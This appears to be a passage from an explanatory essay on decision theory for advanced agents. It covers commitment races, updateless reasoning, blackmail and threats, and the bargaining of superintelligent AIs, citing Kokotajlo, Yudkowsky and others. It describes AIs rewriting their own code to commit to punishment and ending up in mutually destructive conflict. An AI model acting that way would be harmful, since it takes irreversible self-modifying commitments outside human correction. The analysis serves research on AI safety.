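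"Before" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other as it thinks, not to clock time. Each agent adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far, and it wins the race if the other takes its commitment as given when choosing. The archivist decides about the virus at 9:00, two hours after the agent decides about the patch, but he is still ahead if the agent already treats his threat as settled at 7:00. The agent is ahead if the archivist works out that it will refuse before he has chosen his own rule. Stealing the code early may even put the archivist behind, since he learns what the agent will refuse to do by reading it.

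The worst outcomes come when each side commits without knowing about the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet years later, discover that their standards differ, and end up locked into a war.

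Both would have been better off if both had thought longer. But each had a reason to commit early, before it learned something that would make it give way. Kokotajlo expects devastating commitments to be easier for AIs than for people, because an AI can alter its code. He isn't certain the problem is big. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

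### A weaker predictor who wins

Soares and Fallenstein use a bargaining game devised by Vladimir Slepnev to show that an updateless agent can do worse because it predicts a human well. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, so players who write 4 and 3 get $4 and $3. If the total is above 10, neither gets anything.

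The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works, but she has heard that it is a powerful predictor. She reasons that it will choose its number to fit whatever she writes, so she can safely write 9, and the agent is left with 1. Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable.

The human resembles a threatener who never looks at the code. She can't simulate the agent, so she bases her number on a belief that agents of this kind give way rather than on a detailed prediction of its reply. If she thought the agent would write 5 whatever it foresaw, she would also write 5, since 9 would get her nothing. If writing 5 guarantees her $5, writing 9 is better only when the probability that the agent gives way is above 5/9, or about 56%.

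The agent treats her 9 as a fact it has discovered, although she chose the number because of what she believes about agents like it. Whether this is a mistake depends on where she got the belief. If it came from a rumour that would have reached her whatever this agent's procedure did, the agent can do no better than write 1. If the rumour reflects how such agents behave, a policy of writing 5 might have led her to write 5. The same difficulty arose in the researcher's note about programs that always pay.

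### Making it unprofitable to ignore forecasts

A logical agent can ask why a threatener ignores his forecasts. If he would ignore them however his targets behaved, paying him is the better policy. If he ignores them because he expects agents like this one to pay, his rule of ignoring them depends on the agent's decision procedure, and a policy of refusing would have discouraged him from adopting it. Let *c* be the probability that a policy of refusing would have stopped him from adopting the rule. As with the statistician's records, the agent should refuse if *c* is above 1/3.

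An agent with an unusual procedure may have no such influence. If fewer than 40% of targets share its procedure and all the others pay, the targets who share it can't make threatening everyone unprofitable by refusing. The agent is then in the same position as one whose procedure produced only a few of the statistician's records, and it should pay.

An agent can deter threats by refusing only part of the time. Suppose it decides by a random draw that nobody can predict, with a 59% chance of paying. A threatener would lose an average of $2.5 million, so one who cares only about money won't threaten the agent. If someone threatens it anyway, the agent loses an average of $120.5 million, which is less than it would lose by always refusing.

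The agent has to know the threatener's stakes for this to work. If a refusal would cost him only $50 million, the threat would be profitable whenever the chance of payment was above 1/3. The threatener must also be unable to predict the draw. If the original code determines the result, he can forecast it and make the threat only in the 59% of cases where the agent will pay.

Retaliation would make refusals even more expensive for a threatener. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes committing to do an aggressor half as much harm as he has done. In the virus case, this would add $75 million to a threatener's loss from a refusal and raise the share of payers he needs from 60% to about 69%. The commitment would not deter someone who had already committed to threatening everyone, and retaliating might cost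 the agent more than the $150 million it had already lost.

### Threatening a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes a simpler argument from Yudkowsky against giving in. Nobody gains by threatening a rock, because a rock can't respond. An agent can easily behave like a rock, so a rational agent should never do worse than one unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding.

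Yudkowsky's example adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player chooses it, both lose 100. The players are programs that can read each other's code. One of them could threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, and then defect against the cooperator. The threat would be pointless against a rock that always defects, so a program should not include code that makes it cooperate under threat. Yudkowsky thinks it should still be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides.

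The post that quotes him objects that a threatener might have a good reason to nuke the occasional rock. If rocks always escaped, his other victims would turn themselves into rocks too. With the virus's payoffs, threatening a refuser costs him $150 million, and each victim that keeps paying brings in $100 million, so punishing one refuser is worthwhile if it stops two others from becoming refusers. A threatener who does this has in effect become a rock himself, and if his target has too, they each lose $150 million.

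This objection relies on other victims finding out. The original retro blackmail problem has one agent and one demand, so punishing the agent would not keep anyone else paying. If there is an audience, a target can also use it by accepting the damage, which may convince threateners that agents like it don't pay and so save each of those agents $100 million. Yudkowsky's exception for people who pay to punish could be read as covering this threatener, although the threatener punishes for profit. But if the exception does cover him, the comparison with a rock no longer shows that refusing him is best.

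### Whether advanced agents would avoid the race

The 2025 post on ASI argues that superintelligent agents would not need to rush. In its scenario, agents in distant parts of the universe bargain by simulating one another. Each agent must commit before it reads the other's commitment, and before its own thinking takes too much computation for others to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so it can think carefully and commit to a fair share before reading the other's commitment.

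In the post's example, two agents are dividing a pie, and each happens to commit to taking 51%. Each will destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers another, but the punishments get smaller, and each agent ends up with 47%. Larger errors destroy much more of the pie. If both agents claimed 60%, each would be left with 20%, and if both claimed two thirds, they would be left with nothing.

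The author began to withdraw the claim within days. An agent deciding what to commit to may imagine the other side so accurately that the other side's threats influence it before it commits. The author then noticed a possibly fatal flaw. To avoid a hopeless fight, the agent could add an exception and give way to anyone who committed to an ultimatum without realising that the agent would make this exception. If agents do add it, people who commit blindly do better than people who think first, even though the exception seems harmless because nobody can set out to exploit it.

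In blackmail, this would mean paying a threatener who began ignoring forecasts before he understood that doing so would work. Each payment would leave the agent $50 million better off than refusing, but if such agents were common, they would reward the most thoughtless threateners.

A commenter replied that refusing an ultimatum penalises the earlier decision to issue it, even if whoever made that decision can no longer change course. If calculating threateners began to disguise themselves as rocks, targets would grow suspicious of all rocks and refuse them. The post's author thought this might be right. The argument requires refusals to influence minds that may be too simple to model the agent, but those minds might share some of the simpler reasoning from which the agent's decisions are built. The author still thought the rule for dividing the pie might keep a small overlap between commitments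 from becoming a disaster.

The problem remains even if both sides are updateless, because an updateless agent chooses its policy using its initial beliefs. Suppose an agent initially thinks that half of threateners ignore forecasts. A threatener initially thinks that 70% of targets would pay him if he ignored his forecast, and that none would if he used it. The agent expects to lose $75 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so it commits to refusing. The threatener expects to gain $25 million by ignoring his forecast and nothing by using it, so he commits to ignoring it. When they meet, each loses $150 million.

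An updateless agent can learn a fact without letting it change what it does, so neither side has to avoid learning about the other. The hard part is deciding beforehand which facts should change what the agent does. If it pays whenever it discovers that a threatener has bound himself, it avoids the damage but gives threateners a reason to bind themselves. Refusing even then removes that reason, but the agent suffers the damage from anyone who has bound himself anyway. Which policy is better depends on how many threateners respond to it, and the agent has to estimate this from its starting beliefs.

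DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks several of the usual arguments for this are overconfident. Anyone applying such an argument to the agent and threatener just described would have to explain why two parties that have never met should start with compatible estimates of each other.
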